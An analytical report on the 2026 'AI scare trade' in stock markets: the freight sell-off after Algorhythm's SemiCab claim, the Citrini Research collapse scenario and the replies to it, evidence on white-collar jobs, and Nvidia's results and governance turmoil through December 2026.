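The fall in freight shares had the smallest trigger. Shortly before the market opened on Thursday, Algorhythm Holdings, a Florida company, announced that its SemiCab software was letting customers increase their freight volumes by 300% to 400% without hiring more operations staff. Investors could hardly check the claim, because so many people tried to download the supporting 10-page paper that the company's website crashed, according to Dezember and Berger, in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*.

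The freight broker C.H. Robinson closed 15% lower, after falling by a record 24% during the day. Landstar lost 16% on its worst day ever, and Expeditors, which arranges air and sea freight, lost 13%. In Europe, Kuehne + Nagel fell 13% and DSV 11%, as SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* reported.

Algorhythm used to sell karaoke machines as the Singing Machine Company. It changed its name in 2024 and later sold the karaoke business for $500,000. Dezember and Berger valued the whole company at less than $3 million, and SupplyChainBrain at $6 million. The lower figure fits the 3.4 million shares it had at the end of 2025 and a price of about 83 cents before the announcement. The higher figure would require about 5.6 million shares at Thursday's closing price of $1.08, so the company may have issued more by then. The transport companies lost roughly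 3,000 to 6,000 times Algorhythm's value.

SemiCab's record gave little support for such a reaction. It handled thousands of loads a month in India and had no software customers in the United States, while C.H. Robinson manages more than 100,000 shipments a day. Algorhythm Holdings had revenue of $4.4 million in 2025, according to its *Revenue Grows by 1,367% as Total Liabilities Decrease Nearly 50%* (2026). It spent $1.30 to provide each dollar of service, before office costs. These figures are weaker than one would expect from software that had already transformed the economics of freight, although young companies often lose money.

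Trucks are thought to run empty on about a third of their trips, because they deliver one load and then drive to pick up the next. SemiCab says it has cut this empty running by 70%. At that rate, freight that used to take 300 trips, 100 of them empty, would take 230, or 23% fewer.

Matching trucks with loads is a large part of a freight broker's job, so SemiCab came closer to the incumbents' main business than Insurify or Altruist did. But customers also pay a broker to find a reliable truck at short notice, agree a price and deal with late or damaged loads. A broker with more loads has a better chance of finding one for the return journey, so C.H. Robinson could gain more from such software than a newcomer could. Algorhythm was offering its American product to logistics companies as well as shippers. Its spokesman, Brendan Hopkins, said some of the companies whose shares fell "would be beneficiaries".

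Brandon Oglenski of Barclays called the fall "disproportionate to the risk" and recommended buying C.H. Robinson. Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the industry but saw a "decently high probability" that somebody would try. Rosa's view best justifies the selling, but it was just as true on Wednesday, when the shares were much higher.

### The wider market on 12 February

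The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on Thursday 12 February and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 2/12/2026* (2026) attributed the fall to investors selling companies likely to lose out to AI. AppLovin, an advertising software company, fell sharply because of AI competition. But the article also named Cisco as one of the stocks that pulled the market down most, and Cisco had warned of possible higher expenses, not of losing customers to AI. Gold, silver and cryptocurrencies also fell steeply, so some investors were probably selling whatever they could to reduce risk.

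Freight companies cannot have contributed much to the S&P 500's 1.6% fall. The index was worth roughly $62 trillion that month, so shareholders lost about $1 trillion. Seventeen transport companies, including some outside the index, lost $17.4 billion, less than 2% of that amount.

The general market fall also explains part of the transport companies' loss. Their $17.4 billion loss includes those of airlines and railroads, and the Dow Jones Transportation Average, which includes them all, fell 4%. If these shares would have fallen 1.6% anyway with the rest of the market, only about $10 billion of the loss was specific to transport.

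### The companies after February

On 17 April, WTW, Gallagher, Aon and three other insurance brokers were all still below their share prices of 6 February, although the S&P 500 had risen 2.8%, according to Divine. The German broadcaster DW reported that property-services shares were largely stagnant a month after their fall. If investors had simply panicked, the shares would probably have recovered at least partly by then, though other news may have held them down.

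The insurance apps had attracted customers by then, though they still worked badly. Vullierme said in March that ChatGPT rarely suggested the right app unprompted, so users had to know its name. Even so, Tuio was getting about 15% of its new customers through ChatGPT, according to Insurance Post's *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app*. In August Insurify (2026) began offering real-time quotes inside the chat in 11 states. It said 5.7% of its new customers in the first half of 2026 had discovered it through AI conversations, up from 0.15% a year earlier. This growth is fast, but it is in car and home insurance, which the big brokers barely sell.

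Later in 2026 Altruist moved closer to what investors had feared by releasing a version of Hazel that writes complete financial plans. Altruist said this version would let one adviser do much of the work of "a shop full of specialists", though it still sold the program to advisers.

C.H. Robinson reported that it had gained market share and become more profitable, and credited this partly to its own use of AI (Ohlemeier, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*, 2026). Its third-quarter profit rose to $198.5 million, according to dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026).

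C.H. Robinson's shares did not rise with its earnings. A fund's holdings reported in Williams (2026), *C.H. Robinson Worldwide, Inc. $CHRW Shares Newly Acquired*, imply a share price of about $148 at the end of September. That is 26% below the record close of $200.59 on 6 February, reported in iTiger's *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty*, and well below the $196 that analysts predicted on average just after the fall. The record followed a 21% rise in January, which may have been excessive, but $148 is still a tenth below the roughly $165 at which the shares would have stood without that rise. A lower share price despite higher earnings is consistent with investors still doubting the company's profits in the 2030s.

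Algorhythm moved away from freight before it could disrupt the industry. Eleven days after its press release, it announced receiving another $9.5 million under an existing financing deal, more than the company had been worth on the day of the fall. By August it had reported substantial doubt that it could stay in business for another year, according to Equibles' *RIME · Algorhythm Holdings, Inc. · Financials*, and was considering a sale of SemiCab. In September it bought a renewable-energy business with its own shares and dismissed its chief executive, Gary Atkinson, according to secwatch.observer's *Algorhythm acquires Azure Energy renewable assets for $23M stock; new CEO appointed* (2026). A month later it was promoting a way to generate electricity from low-value wood.

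## The Citrini essay and the market fall of 23 February

Most of the falls in particular industries' shares earlier in February followed a product launch or a press release, however small. On Sunday 22 February, an investment newsletter published a story about what might happen if the fears behind those falls all came true at once. American shares fell the next day, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

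Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on two years of economic collapse. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic who had become the top finance writer on the newsletter site Substack, according to Fortune (2026). The idea came from Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", a phrase repeated in the headline of Das's *Meet Alap Shah* (2026).

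In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a high of almost 8,000 in October 2026. The actual unemployment rate was 4.28% when the essay appeared, so roughly 10 million more people would be out of work. The index would be at about 4,960, which is 28% below its level on the Friday before publication.

### The scenario step by step

The trouble starts with software. By late 2025, AI coding agents are good enough for a competent developer to copy the main functions of a typical business program in weeks. The threat of doing so can be enough for customers to negotiate lower prices. One supplier expects to raise its price by 5% but has to cut it by 30%. Large customers also dismiss 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their per-user software licences. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, then cuts its own workforce by 15% and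 spends the savings on AI.

Other companies with many office workers do the same. Citrini Research imagines a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%. In the scenario, a weak economy doesn't slow the spread of AI because of these savings. Companies with falling sales have even more reason to replace staff, and Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue during the slump.

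In the essay's scenario, AI agents begin to shop for consumers in early 2027. They cancel unused subscriptions, look for cheaper insurance every year and compare dozens of delivery apps for each meal. Home buyers in big cities, who used to pay their brokers 2.5% to 3%, now pay under 1%. Agents also avoid card fees of 2% to 3% by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express all suffer. Some details are careless. For example, shares in Discover fall in 2027, although Capital One bought the card company in 2025.

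Next, consumers spend less. A product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year loses her job and drives for Uber for $45,000. People like her push down pay for those already doing such work, and office workers who still have jobs save more in case they lose them. Citrini Research estimates that the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of all consumer spending. On that basis, a 2% fall in office employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession. Companies whose sales have fallen buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats.

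The slump then reaches lenders. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, which falls to 58 cents on the dollar. Much of the money in such loans comes from life insurers that the big investment firms own. Regulators make these insurers hold more capital against the loans, just when capital is hard to raise, and shares crash in November.

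The software loans alone could hardly do so much damage. Direct lenders held about $500 billion of them at the end of 2025. If every one fell to 58 cents on the dollar, the loss would be $210 billion, less than a third of what shareholders in the S&P 500 lost on the Monday after the essay appeared. The memo's scenario also depends on confusion. People panic because they don't know who bears the losses, since the insurers have passed some of the risk to related companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. That fear is reasonable, because banks stopped trusting each other in 2008 for a similar reason.

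In Citrini's scenario, mortgages are the last part of the economy to be hit, and the damage has only begun by June 2028. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep earning roughly as much as when they took out their loans. House prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. Citrini (2026) warns that if the mortgage market cracks, the fall in share prices could approach the 57% seen in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

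The figures in the memo do not yet imply large losses for mortgage lenders. Its typical borrower paid 20% up front, so a $1 million house came with an $800,000 loan. After an 11% fall the house is worth $890,000, and an owner who loses a job can still sell it and repay the bank. Lenders would start losing money on such loans after a fall of about 20%, or somewhat less with selling costs included. The housing step therefore requires prices to fall roughly twice as far as they have in the memo, and owners to be out of work so long that they have to sell.

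The government could interrupt this, but it is short of money. It gets most of its revenue by taxing pay, and workers' share of national income has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Federal receipts are 12% below forecast. Congress is arguing about a tax on AI computing when the memo ends.

### The fall on 23 February

On Monday the Dow lost 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 lost 1.0%. Software shares fell again, as did shares of several payment and delivery companies that the essay had named, including American Express and DoorDash. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) reported that IBM fell about 13%. Burry, the investor who attacked Nvidia's accounts later that week, had shared the essay with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

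The essay contained almost no new facts, but a small change in investors' expectations could move the market by that much. Suppose investors believed the S&P 500 would either keep its value or fall to 4,960, a loss of 28%. The index would then drop 1.0% if they raised their estimate of the chance of that loss by slightly less than four percentage points. If they feared the worse version, in which the index drops to about 3,500, two points would be enough. A vivid story could plausibly cause such a change, especially after three weeks in which shares in one industry after another had fallen for similar reasons.

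But investors had other worries that Monday. President Trump's emergency tariffs had just ended, and he was replacing them with new ones under a different law, known as Section 122. Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026), in *CIO Weekly Bulletin*, told clients of the bank Citi that American tariffs would therefore be lower on average in 2026. Lower tariffs help most companies, but importers still had to guess which tariffs would come next. The new 10% tariffs took effect on Tuesday, and Brady (2026) reported that European shares fell.

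Tariffs could explain a general fall, but they don't explain well why American Express and DoorDash, which import very little, were among the companies that fell most. Investors who sold those shares were more likely thinking about AI or weaker consumer spending, and the essay combined the two. The timing also fits, because Monday was the first trading day after the essay appeared.

An announcement by Anthropic is a better explanation for IBM's 13% fall than the essay, which does not mention IBM. Anthropic had said that Claude could help companies update programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Many banks and government agencies still run COBOL programs on IBM's large computers, partly because rewriting them is slow and risky. If AI makes that work cheap, IBM could lose some of these customers. IBM's fall was the day's largest among well-known companies, but it is therefore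 weak evidence of Citrini's influence. IBM also counts for much more in the Dow than in the S&P 500, which helps explain why the Dow fell further.

The essay's effect is harder to separate from that of the wider fear of AI. Software shares had been falling for months, and some of Monday's sellers would probably have sold anyway. A good test would compare companies the essay named with similar companies it did not name. If Mastercard and DoorDash fell much further than rivals with the same business, the essay probably caused the difference. Without that comparison, the falls in the named companies suggest that the essay had an effect, but they cannot show how much of the day's loss it caused.

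The effect on the whole market was brief. By Tuesday's close the S&P 500 had recovered to within 0.3% of the previous Friday's level, and on Wednesday it closed 0.5% above that level. Investors who on Monday raised their estimate of the chance of a collapse seem to have lowered it again within two days, or found enough good news elsewhere to offset the added risk.

### The replies

On Tuesday, Flight (2026) replied to the essay for the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the reply under the title *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight disputes several steps of the scenario, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

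The first concerns speed. Flight pointed out that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showed no sudden rise in the share of people who used AI at work every day. Employers were also advertising 11% more jobs for software engineers than a year earlier, although software engineering was the work AI could do best.

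This was good evidence that mass replacement had not begun by February 2026, but weaker evidence about 2027, because the coding agents in the essay had improved only a few months before the survey. The usual pattern of adoption also does not show how fast adoption will be at its peak, or how many jobs will be lost before it slows. The number of advertised jobs can also rise from a low level, and companies do not fill every job they advertise.

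Flight next argued that computing power is scarce. If companies tried to replace office workers in large numbers, they would need far more of it, and its price would rise. Once a task cost more to run on a computer than to give to a person, companies would keep the person.

In the essay, a Claude agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. Computing would have to become 75 times as expensive before the agent cost as much as the manager. The $200 figure is fictional, and an agent that works all day on hard tasks may cost far more. But if the true cost is anywhere near that, a modest shortage of computing would not protect most well-paid jobs. Nvidia also expected the cost of producing tokens to keep falling steeply. Scarcity is a good reason to expect the change to take longer than two years, but it gives little reason to think the change will never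 happen.

The third argument was about demand. Citrini Research used the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Flight replied that measured output cannot keep rising while total spending collapses. In the national accounts, everything produced is either bought by someone or added to inventories, so if output rises while consumers buy less, companies, the government or foreigners must be buying more.

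Flight was right that Ghost GDP makes little sense if taken literally. But the same accounting rule allows a recession. When people spend less and nobody else spends more, companies cannot sell what they make, so they produce less and the accounts balance at a lower level. This happens in the essay by the second quarter of 2027, when output has shrunk for two quarters in a row. The accounting objection therefore applies to the boom in the first half of the story but not to the slump in the second half.

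Flight made the better point that wages a company no longer pays become profits, lower prices or payments to AI suppliers, all of which lead to some spending. Governments that face mass unemployment would probably also tax the winners and support the losers.

The economics blogger Noah Smith dismissed the essay more briefly, calling it a scary bedtime story. The phrase also appears in eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, whose title refers to Shah. The label is fair in one respect, because a story can make events seem to follow from one another without showing that each is large enough to cause the next, as the essay does with the software loans and house prices above.

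Citrini Research answers several of these objections in the essay. It argues that the new jobs created by earlier technologies all needed a human to do them, whereas AI can also learn the work that displaced people would move into. It also argues that a recession wouldn't stop companies from buying AI, because a company can save money by buying more of it. It explains the government's slowness by saying that pandemic benefits were easier to agree on because everyone expected them to be temporary.

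The last answer is the weakest. American politicians approved enormous support for households within weeks in 2020, although they did not know how long the pandemic would last. They might well quarrel over a permanent tax on AI, but they could send out temporary payments in the meantime. The answer about new jobs is more serious, because past experience is a poor guide to a technology that can do most of the new work too.

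In March, Van Geelen's firm was still recommending suppliers of parts for AI data centers, and later that spring it wrote that investors had sold some useful software companies along with the vulnerable ones. It was not investing as if collapse were near, which suggests that Citrini meant the label "scenario" seriously. Both views are still consistent with the essay, in which AI suppliers do well until the end.

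### The assumption that matters most

The scenario depends mainly on the assumption that nothing replaces the spending of workers who lose their jobs. If something did, companies would keep their customers and have no reason to start the next round of cuts.

The company in the example pays its workers $30 million less. It pays half of that to AI suppliers and saves the other half. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and shareholders spend 30 cents. AI suppliers spend everything they receive on chips, electricity and buildings. The table shows the first effect on domestic demand, before displaced workers find other jobs or receive benefits.

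| Change in spending, millions of dollars | Company keeps the savings as profit | Company cuts its prices | Company keeps the savings, and two thirds of AI spending goes on imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | −27.0 | −27.0 | −27.0 |
| AI suppliers | +15.0 | +15.0 | +5.0 |
| Shareholders | +4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Customers who pay less | 0 | +13.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−7.5** | **+1.5** | **−17.5** |

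Demand rises slightly if the company cuts its prices, because its customers have $15 million more to spend on other things, but falls if the company keeps the savings. The fall is much larger if the chips are imported, because the extra spending on them creates income in Taiwan or South Korea instead.

The outcome depends just as much on what the workers do next. If they all found jobs at half their old pay, their spending would fall by $13.5 million instead of $27 million, and the first column would show a rise of $6 million. The product manager who becomes an Uber driver keeps only a quarter of her pay, which is near the pessimistic end of the possible outcomes.

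Citrini Research counts the profits that companies lose when shopping agents force them to cut prices for deliveries, insurance, house sales and card payments, but it says little about the customers who now pay less. A family that saves $20,000 on a broker's commission can spend it on something else. If AI makes markets as competitive as the essay describes, more of the savings should reach consumers, and the outcome in the second column of the table becomes more likely than the one in the first.

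That would not help everyone. Someone who loses a $180,000 salary gains little from cheaper deliveries and may still default on a mortgage while total spending holds up. The essay could be right that many well-paid workers would suffer badly, even if it is wrong about a general collapse.

The essay's two-year collapse depends on AI replacing workers quickly and everyone else adjusting slowly. If companies replaced 1% of office workers each year, most of them could probably retrain, retire or move, and governments would have time to change their taxes. If companies replaced 10% a year, other spending would have to grow very quickly to make up for what those workers no longer spent.

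### Jobs and output by late 2026

By November 2026 there was some evidence of lost office jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

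White-collar employment had been shrinking for almost three years on this measure, so the job market in February was less healthy than Flight suggested. The pattern resembles the start of the Citrini scenario, in which office jobs shrink while construction, healthcare and the trades hold up, but the decline began long before AI agents could do much office work. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made many of them more careful afterward. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

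The figure of 1.5 million is also less certain than the 700,000, because it depends on extending the pre-pandemic trend to 2026. If white-collar employment was growing unusually fast before the pandemic, the figure would overstate the shortfall.

More importantly, the researchers found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the essay, the damage comes from high earners who lose their salaries, stop spending and miss mortgage payments. Graduates who cannot find a first office job are in serious trouble too, but most have no mortgage or large salary to lose. The same number of missing jobs should therefore harm spending and banks much less than in the essay's scenario.

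Citrini's own rule gives a rough upper limit on the fall in spending. The essay counts half of all American workers, or about 80 million people, as white-collar. A loss of 700,000 jobs is 0.9% of that total, which under the rule would reduce spending on non-essentials by 1.3% to 1.8%. Spread over three and a half years, that is too little to cause a recession, and the new jobs elsewhere would offset part of it.

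The evidence that AI is responsible is stronger for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Comparing people of the same age helps rule out causes that would affect the whole age group, such as a general fall in graduate hiring. Interest rates are harder to rule out, because technology companies employ many people in exposed jobs and also suffer more than most when borrowing becomes expensive.

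The 19% gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost. If both groups started with 100,000 workers, and exposed jobs fell to 90,000 while other jobs rose to 111,000, the gap would be 19% but only 10% of exposed jobs would have gone. Some of the young people who would have taken those jobs may now be working in the other group. The study is therefore much better evidence of which jobs young people get than of how many have no job, and its title includes a warning against reading it as evidence of widespread displacement.

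The study still gives some support to the first step of the scenario. The easiest way for companies to start replacing people with AI would be to hire fewer beginners, because that requires no layoffs. If AI keeps improving, they could then replace more experienced workers. The study cannot show whether that will happen, and a lack of beginners could eventually make experienced workers more valuable.

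The AI boom had a small effect on output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the extra spending by shareholders who felt richer because of the stock market boom. He described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

This does not fit the boom in the essay, where output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Without such a boom, companies have no huge savings to keep, and Ghost GDP would not exist. But AI could still have replaced some workers even if productivity gains are small. If the economy produced the same amount without the 1.5 million missing workers, output per worker would be about 0.9% higher. Over three years that is 0.3% a year, which is easy to miss because economists often revise the figures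 by more than that.

Furman's estimate also weakens one of Flight's arguments. Flight put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, and expected it to support demand if wages fell. Furman found that most of the money spent on data centers went on imports, so even a large boom had added little to output. The two percentages measure different things, since Flight's is a year's spending and Furman's is the resulting gain in output. But they suggest that the third column of the table above may be closer to the truth than the first. If many office workers lost their jobs, investment in American data centers would replace only a small part of their spending.

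### The essay's forecasts for 2026

The table compares the memo's events that are dated 2026 with the nearest real figures.

| In the essay | In reality |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October 2026 | About 7,400 in early December |
| Shares in companies threatened by AI fall 40% to 60% | The S&P software index was just over 33% below its peak in April, and software shares then recovered |
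| Layoffs caused by AI begin in early 2026 | White-collar jobs fell short mainly because companies hired fewer people |
| Output per hour grows at the fastest rate since the 1950s | Productivity gains were "debatable and not large" |
| Large cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter during the slump | Their plans for 2026 came to as much as $185 billion a quarter |

The essay was most accurate about AI spending, which Citrini had followed for years. It was also right that Nvidia's revenue would keep setting records. It was less accurate about AI's effects outside the technology industry, the part that made it frightening.

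The essay's forecast for share prices was too high, judging by the index's level in December. *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026) gives the December figure, which is about 7% above the level on the Friday before the essay appeared. The comparison for software is less clear because companies fared very differently, and Intuit's loss for the year was well within the essay's range.

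Share prices did fall sharply in the autumn, as in the memo. Bruce (2026), in *Stock market 'corrects'*, reported that the Dow closed at 48,147 on 20 November, down 11% from a high of 54,349. By early December it had recovered about half of the loss.

The reasons were almost the reverse of those in the essay. Bruce wrote that traders were worried about the returns on AI investment and data centers, whereas in the essay AI suppliers prosper and their customers' customers run out of money. Bond investors also behaved differently. In the essay, they notice the weakness in consumer spending before anyone else, and the yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October. In November, *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* (Brady, 2026) described a fall in share prices "with no flight to safety". If investors had feared a slump like Citrini's, they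 should have been buying government bonds, which gain value when interest rates fall.

Inflation may explain the difference. The essay ends with the threat of deflation, but inflation was one of the main worries in 2026, partly because of the war in Iran. Inflation makes bonds less attractive even when investors are nervous about shares. The bond market is therefore weaker evidence against the scenario than it would have been in a year of stable prices.

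The private lenders' troubles also developed differently from those in the essay. The essay assumes that investors in private lending funds are locked in for seven to ten years, so its crisis has to spread through the insurers, but some funds let investors withdraw every quarter. In February Moore and colleagues expected defaults to rise only gradually and were watching for investors who wanted their money back.

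Most of the worst events in the essay's scenario are still in the future. In the scenario, Mastercard reports its bad quarter in April 2027, the recession is under way by that summer, and Zendesk defaults in September.

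## Nvidia's results and share price from March to December 2026

Neither the collapse Citrini imagined nor the drop in orders Nvidia's shareholders feared in February had begun by December 2026. Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October was 70% higher than in the quarter it had reported in February. Yet its shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November, nearly a third below their close on 26 February.

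### Three more record quarters

The table puts the three later reports next to February's, with revenue and guidance in billions of dollars.

| Results published | Revenue | Growth on the year | Nvidia's earlier guidance for the quarter | Guidance for the next quarter | Share reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 68.1 | 73% | 65.0 | 78.0 | −5.5% the next day |
| May | 81.6 | 85% | 78.0 | 91.0 | −1.3% to −1.8% the next day |
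| 26 August | 96.2 | 106% | 91.0 | 108.0 | more than +4% that evening |
| 17 November | 115.8 | 103% | 108.0 | about 130 | fell the next day, as on the four trading days before |

The range for May comes from Tiarsmith's *Nvidia Has Fallen After Four Straight Earnings Beats* (2026), and the latest guidance comes from CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*.

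Nvidia's revenue exceeded the company's own guidance every time, by 4.8% in February, 4.6% in May, 5.7% in August and 7.2% in November. Analysts made little allowance for this pattern. Before the August report, they expected about $92 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia posts $96.2 billion in revenue, cruising past estimates of $92 billion*), only 1% more than Nvidia had forecast. An investor who assumed that Nvidia would beat its guidance by the usual 4.7% would have expected $95.3 billion. The actual figure was 1% above that, compared with the 4.6% surprise reported in the headlines.

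This may partly explain why good results did so little to lift the shares. By August Nvidia had beaten the consensus forecast for earnings per share five times in a row, by 3.6% to 8.0%, but the shares had fallen after the last four of those reports. Tiarsmith thought guidance mattered more than the results.

The August report fits that view. Gerut reported that Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth in fiscal 2028 implied about $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected for that year. The shares rose that evening and reached a record within six weeks, although February had shown that evening prices are a poor guide.

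In November Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion, up 105% from a year earlier but only 9% from the previous quarter. The quarterly figure understates the growth of the business, because the previous quarter's profit had included large gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies. Operating income, which excludes those gains, rose 22% from the previous quarter, and adjusted profit per share rose 21%, from $2.22 to $2.68.

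If Nvidia meets its latest guidance, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion, 96% more than the year before. In early October, analysts expected growth of 90%. So far, the business has done better than even optimists forecast in February.

### From a low in March to a record in October

The shares kept falling for a month after 26 February. On 30 March they were down 11% for the year, which puts them at about $166. Investors were still questioning the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026).

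Nvidia's shares then recovered to $215 by early May. The company reported another record quarter after that, but the shares closed at $213.05 on 25 August. Matt Bryson of the broker Wedbush said that month that the stock was "roughly unchanged from October of last year".

On 6 October the shares reached $243.37 during the day, valuing Nvidia at $5.86 trillion. According to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026), the direct causes were the forecast for fiscal 2028 and a $150 billion addition to Nvidia's share buyback program, the largest such authorization ever.

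Nvidia greatly increased the buybacks that Arcuri of UBS had asked about in February. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in buybacks and dividends in the three months to 25 October, up from $4.1 billion in the January quarter.

The timing was unlucky because the shares hit their record in the same quarter. At the end of that quarter, Nvidia still had permission to spend $227.3 billion on its own shares, enough to buy 3.9% of the company at the record price or 7.5% at the price on 20 November.

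### The fall in October and November

The shares fell in the week of the record and in each of the next six weeks. This was their longest run of weekly losses since July 2008, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). The table divides the period up to 4 December by the main news. Most of its prices are estimated from published percentage changes and market values. The first price is the highest close, which was slightly below the record of $243.37.

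| Period | Share price | Change | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 11 November | $238 to $174 | −27% | Doubts about demand for AI, then the first reports about Huang |
| 12 and 13 November | $174 to $163 | −6% | Huang's resignation |
| 16 to 19 November | $163 to $146 | −10% | Results, and a first report of a regulator's inquiry |
| 20 November | $146 to $126 | −14% | Report that the inquiry concerns accounting |
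| 23 November | $126 to $165 | +31.5% | Huang's reinstatement |
| 24 November to 3 December | $165 to $150 | −9% | Huang's testimony to Congress |
| 4 December | $150 to $139 | −8% | OpenAI's missed targets, and Nvidia's late quarterly report |

More than half of shareholders' losses between the record and 20 November came before Huang resigned. MarketWatch described investors in that period as questioning whether demand for AI could last. The general fall on 30 October, after the cloud companies' results, also came before the resignation. In the last few days before he resigned, however, worries about Huang had joined those about AI. The board opened an investigation of him on 8 November, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Nvidia handed downgrade on Jensen Huang and AI uncertainty*, reported an analyst's downgrade on 11 November that cited both worries.

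Huang resigned on 12 November, over personal relationships that he had not reported to the company. The shares fell only about 6% in those two days, perhaps because investors had half expected it.

Nvidia published its results on 17 November. The same day, its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules on what companies tell their shareholders, was investigating Nvidia. The shares fell the next day, but the other news makes it impossible to tell whether the results caused the fall.

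The 14% fall on Friday 20 November was a separate event. According to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), it cut Nvidia's value by about $490 billion, almost twice the loss of 26 February, and was the steepest one-day fall since January 2025. The results had been public for almost three days by then. The new information was a Reuters report that SEC enforcement staff were examining possible accounting issues, but the shares were already down when it appeared that afternoon, so it cannot explain the whole 14%.

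Little was known about the SEC's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, cites a source who said it was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges. Reuters noted that investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and that many end without action.

Press reports pointed to a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country. The company used to go by each customer's billing address, but in 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which removed Singapore from the list. One of its customers there was Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of breaking American export controls on chips. The switch would not alter Nvidia's total revenue or profit, so if the inquiry is about that change, the issue is whether Nvidia told investors enough about its customers, and its reported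 profits may be accurate. Neither Reuters nor The New York Times could say which accounting issues the SEC was looking at.

Some of the selling had little to do with profit estimates. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research said fund managers who had held Nvidia as a "safety stock" were selling, and that nobody was in a hurry to buy until they knew who would run the company.

### Huang's return and the late quarterly report

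Nvidia announced on Monday 23 November that its board had unanimously reinstated Huang, and the shares had their best day since May 2003, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). President Trump said he had persuaded the directors to take Huang back.

Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, attributes about a quarter of Nvidia's market value that day to the announcement. A 31.5% rise on $3.03 trillion does come to about $950 billion, but the headline overstates Huang's effect. The Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5% on the same day. If Nvidia made up 9% of that index, its jump added 2.8 percentage points, and the other companies still rose by about 4% on average. Some of Nvidia's gain was therefore probably part of a general recovery, although the news about Huang may have helped cause that recovery.

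Trump also wrote that the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. This gave some reassurance to shareholders who had feared a criminal case, so it is unclear how much of the price rise came from that reassurance and how much from having Huang as chief executive.

With Huang still in charge, the shares lost two thirds of their gain within eight trading days. They were at $155.38 by 25 November, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Nvidia's Rebound Faded*, and at about $139 on 4 December.

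The fall of 7.8% on 4 December had two likely causes. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets, and the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late (Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026)). The OpenAI report revived doubts about whether AI customers could pay their bills.

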